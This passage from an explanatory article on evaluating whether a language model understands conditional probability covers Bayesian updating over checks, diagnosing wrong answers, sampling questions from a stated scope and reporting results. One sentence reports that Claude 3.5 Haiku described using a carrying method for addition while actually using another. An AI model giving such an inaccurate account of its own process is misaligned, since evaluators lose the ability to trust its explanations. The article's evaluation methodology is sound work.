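The model's answers agree, so it passes this check. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on this law, and all of them obeyed it almost exactly in an artificial problem that included every number. Either all seven understand the law, or a model can pass this check without understanding it. The tester therefore counts the pass as modest evidence of understanding.

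The last check uses an urn with two white and two black marbles. Someone draws two marbles without putting the first one back, and the second is white. The question is how likely it is that the first was white, and the model answers 1/2. The correct answer is 1/3. The second marble is one of the two white ones, so the first was one of the other three, and only one of those is white.

The table shows how the probability changes. The percentages in the middle columns are invented, and each takes the earlier results into account.

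| Check | Result | Chance of this result with understanding | Chance without it | Ratio | Probability of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quiz questions | All right | – | – | 2.85 | 74% |
| New shares for the two machines | Right | 90% | 45% | 2 | 85% |
| Linked questions | Consistent | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 90% |
| Marbles | Wrong | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 68% |

One failure has outweighed two successes. How much that failure should count depends on how often people who understand the subject make the same mistake. Díaz and de la Fuente (2006), in *Assessing Psychology Students' Difficulties with Conditional Probability and Bayesian Reasoning*, tested 206 psychology students after they had been taught the topic. On the forward question, which asked about the second marble given that the first was white, 60% answered correctly. Only 25% got the reversed question right, which is no better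 than guessing among its four options. So at most 42% (25 ÷ 60) of the students who got the forward question right also got the reversed one right.

If "understands" meant only what it takes to answer the forward question, a wrong answer to the reversed one would therefore have a probability of at least 58% rather than 20%. The ratio would be 0.58 ÷ 0.80 = 0.73, and the probability of understanding would fall only to 86%. The tester's claim covers unfamiliar situations, so 20% is the better figure here. Without a claim written down in advance, the tester might choose whichever figure gave the conclusion they preferred.

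The quiz could hardly have predicted this failure. *Assessing Students' Difficulties with Conditional Probability and Bayesian Reasoning* (Díaz and de la Fuente, 2007), a later study of 414 students, found that formal knowledge of the topic was unrelated to the common biases in reasoning about it.

### Reading a wrong answer

The model may have given the wrong answer for reasons largely unrelated to conditional probability. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a missing ability. One of their examples is letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Models did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet, and some researchers took this as evidence that models can't reason by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled puzzles required counting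 letter positions, which the models did badly without a program to help. The two explanations predict different results on a puzzle that requires analogy but not counting.

A tester can separate the main causes by asking again and changing one thing at a time:

| Likely cause | What the tester finds |
|---|---|
| A slip | The model usually gets the same question right on other attempts |
| Unclear wording | It gets a clearer version right, and people also misread the original |
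| Format or scoring | Its working reaches the right answer, but the scoring program rejects or misreads it |
| Another missing ability | It gets the question right when the numbers are easier or it can use a calculator |
| Too little room to work | It gets the question right when it can write out its steps |
| Missing understanding | It makes the same mistake in every wording and on new questions, and one wrong rule predicts its answers |

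An average score hides these differences. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In the first task, which used simple data tables, a model tended to give consistent results when given the same question again, and some questions were much harder than others. In the second, which asked whether arguments were logically valid, results for the same question varied more. Repeated attempts would help more with errors on the second task than with those on the first.

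Potash used rewording to make a similar distinction. Potash asked each model to estimate a probability directly and to estimate the parts from which it can be calculated, then measured inconsistency as the gap between the two results. Some of the questions were asked in three wordings to separate the part of the gap that changed with the wording from the part that persisted. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but the persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, on a scale where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The 95% intervals (0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini and 0 to 0.25 for GLM) overlap too much to show that the models differ. The method is still useful because averaging several answers can reduce the part that changes with the wording but not the part that persists.

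Before asking again, a tester should read what the model wrote. The AAIMES Network's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international group of government AI evaluators, recommends searching the transcripts of failed runs for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. The tester should check right answers just as closely, because reviewing only the failures can only raise the score.

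In the marble case, the model writes that the first draw can't depend on the second, so two marbles out of four were white. The tester rewords the question three times, then asks two new questions about playing cards and raffle tickets. The model makes the same mistake every time. Díaz and de la Fuente call this the fallacy of the time axis, the belief that a condition has to come before the event whose probability it changes.

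The six wrong answers are closely related, so the tester treats them as one result. Suppose a model that understands the subject would fail this way 5% of the time, and one that doesn't would fail this way 60% of the time. The ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.60 = 0.083. It replaces the 0.25 in the table, and the probability of understanding falls to 42%. If the model had got all five follow-up questions right, the first error would have looked like a slip, and the probability would have stayed close to 90%.

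The failure is more puzzling because the factory problem also requires reasoning about an earlier event, which machine made the part, from a later one, the discovery of a defect. The model therefore reasons backwards in time only when a question looks like a standard exercise, which suggests a routine tied to one type of problem. The students showed a similar pattern, since 57% of them solved a two-machine problem.

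A single probability describes such a mixture badly. If the quiz had been new, the starting ratio would have been 37, and the same failures would have left the probability of understanding at 90%, even though the model got every marble question wrong. The tester learns more by identifying which cases the model can handle. The evidence so far suggests that the model reliably solves problems that state how common each source is and how often it produces the result. The tester arrived at this narrower claim after seeing the answers, so the claim needs a test on new questions.

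### Sampling questions from a stated scope

*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) proposes a framework that suits this kind of claim. The tester first defines a scope, which is a set of questions and a rule for drawing them at random. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means "ridiculous". A system understands the scope if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer. It doesn't have to know everything, since "I don't know" is a good answer to an unsolved problem, though it may be a ridiculous answer to 1 + 1.

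This definition refers only to answers, so Block's lookup machine would satisfy it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept that kind of consequence. They argue that a concept has no meaning beyond its observable effects, and that theories about inner workings are too vague to apply rigorously.

No tester can ask every question in a large scope, but random sampling puts a limit on the failure rate. If the model gives ridiculous answers to a fraction r of the scope, the chance that n random questions reveal none of them is (1 − r)^n. To be 95% confident that r is below 1%, the tester needs enough questions to satisfy

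0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

That means 299 questions without a ridiculous answer. A target of 0.1% requires 2,995. Even if the quiz's ten questions were a random sample, ten clean answers would rule out only failure rates above 26%. The test can continue after one or two ridiculous answers, but it will need more questions. With three ridiculous answers in 1,000, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.94%.

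For the narrower claim, the tester writes a program that generates problems with two to four sources, random percentages and varied settings, such as factories, medical tests and spam filters. An answer counts as ridiculous if it isn't between 0 and 1, or if it stays the same when the shares change drastically. The definition has to be this narrow because a model that made an ordinary slip on 5% of questions would have practically no chance of answering 299 without a slip.

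The model gets 287 of the 299 right, or 96%, and gives no ridiculous answers. The 95% interval for its accuracy is 93% to 98%. The similarity of the questions no longer weakens the evidence, because the claim concerns only questions from the same program and the tester drew each one independently.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that explanations can reduce the number of questions a tester needs to ask. If a model gives a definite procedure for half of the scope, the tester can check the procedure and use every remaining question on the other half. This assumes that the model follows the procedure every time it answers. That assumption can fail, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added by carrying the 1 but used a different method. It is safer if the model writes a program and the tester runs that program instead of the model.

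Sampling can't reveal anything about questions outside the scope. The marble problem wasn't in the generator, so a tester who had started there would never have found the failure. Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out that people who define a scope also tend to leave out questions that seem too obvious to ask. Sampling can also miss rare failures. If one haiku question in 1,000 involves a three-line poem about a frog, a random sample of 299 will contain no such question 74% of the time, and a model that got every frog poem wrong would still meet the 1% target. Random selection also doesn't correct a faulty answer key, or stop a model from reciting answers if the questions come from a published collection.

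Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models didn't understand any substantial domain. The example in their paper is a ChatGPT conversation from November 2023, so their conclusion is weak evidence about current models, but anyone can apply their procedure to a new model.

### When a forecast is enough

Many users don't need to know whether a model understands. Suppose the factory wants to trace defective parts to the right machine, and its questions always have the same form. It needs an estimate of how often the model will be right, which it can get by checking the model's answers to a random sample of its own past questions. If 96% accuracy is good enough, it makes no practical difference to the factory whether the model has a concept or a routine.

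The forecast holds only while the questions and the model stay the same. The factory should test again if the supplier updates the model or if a third machine changes the form of the questions. Some researchers try to forecast beyond the questions they tested. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks by how much they demand of various abilities, builds a profile of each model from its results, and uses the ratings and profiles to predict success on individual new questions. It reports that these predictions beat those of other methods, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks.

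Testing whether a model understands is worth the extra work when the questions it will face can't be sampled in advance. A statistics tutor, for example, has to answer whatever students ask. Users also need more than an average score if rare mistakes would do serious harm.

### Writing up the finding

A reader can use a result only if the report says what the tester did. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as a setting that affects the model's output. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. For the invented case, a short report could read as follows:

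| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model reliably solves conditional probability problems that state how common each source is and how often it produces the result. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that it understands conditional probability as an introductory course teaches it. |
| Scope | Problems in English with two to four sources, from the tester's own generator. The scope excludes problems that leave the student to work out the rates, such as those about marbles and cards. |
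| Model | Model X, version of 12 October 2026, at default settings, with written reasoning and no tools. The tester has no ties to the developer. |
| Checks | The tester verified the answer key. The model got 10 of 10 quiz questions right, though it may have memorised them. It passed a changed version of one problem and a set of linked questions. On 299 new problems it got 96% right (95% interval 93% to 98%) and gave no ridiculous answers. It gave the same wrong answer to a reversed marble question in four wordings and made the same mistake on two similar questions. The tester didn't examine its inner workings. |
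| Human comparison | Of 206 psychology students who had studied the topic, 57% solved a two-machine problem and 25% solved the reversed marble question. They took a different test under different conditions, so the comparison is rough. |
| What would overturn it | For the narrower claim, a new random sample with accuracy well below 93%, or a mistake in the generator's answers. For the doubt about the broader claim, right answers to a varied set of new questions in which a later event bears on an earlier one. |
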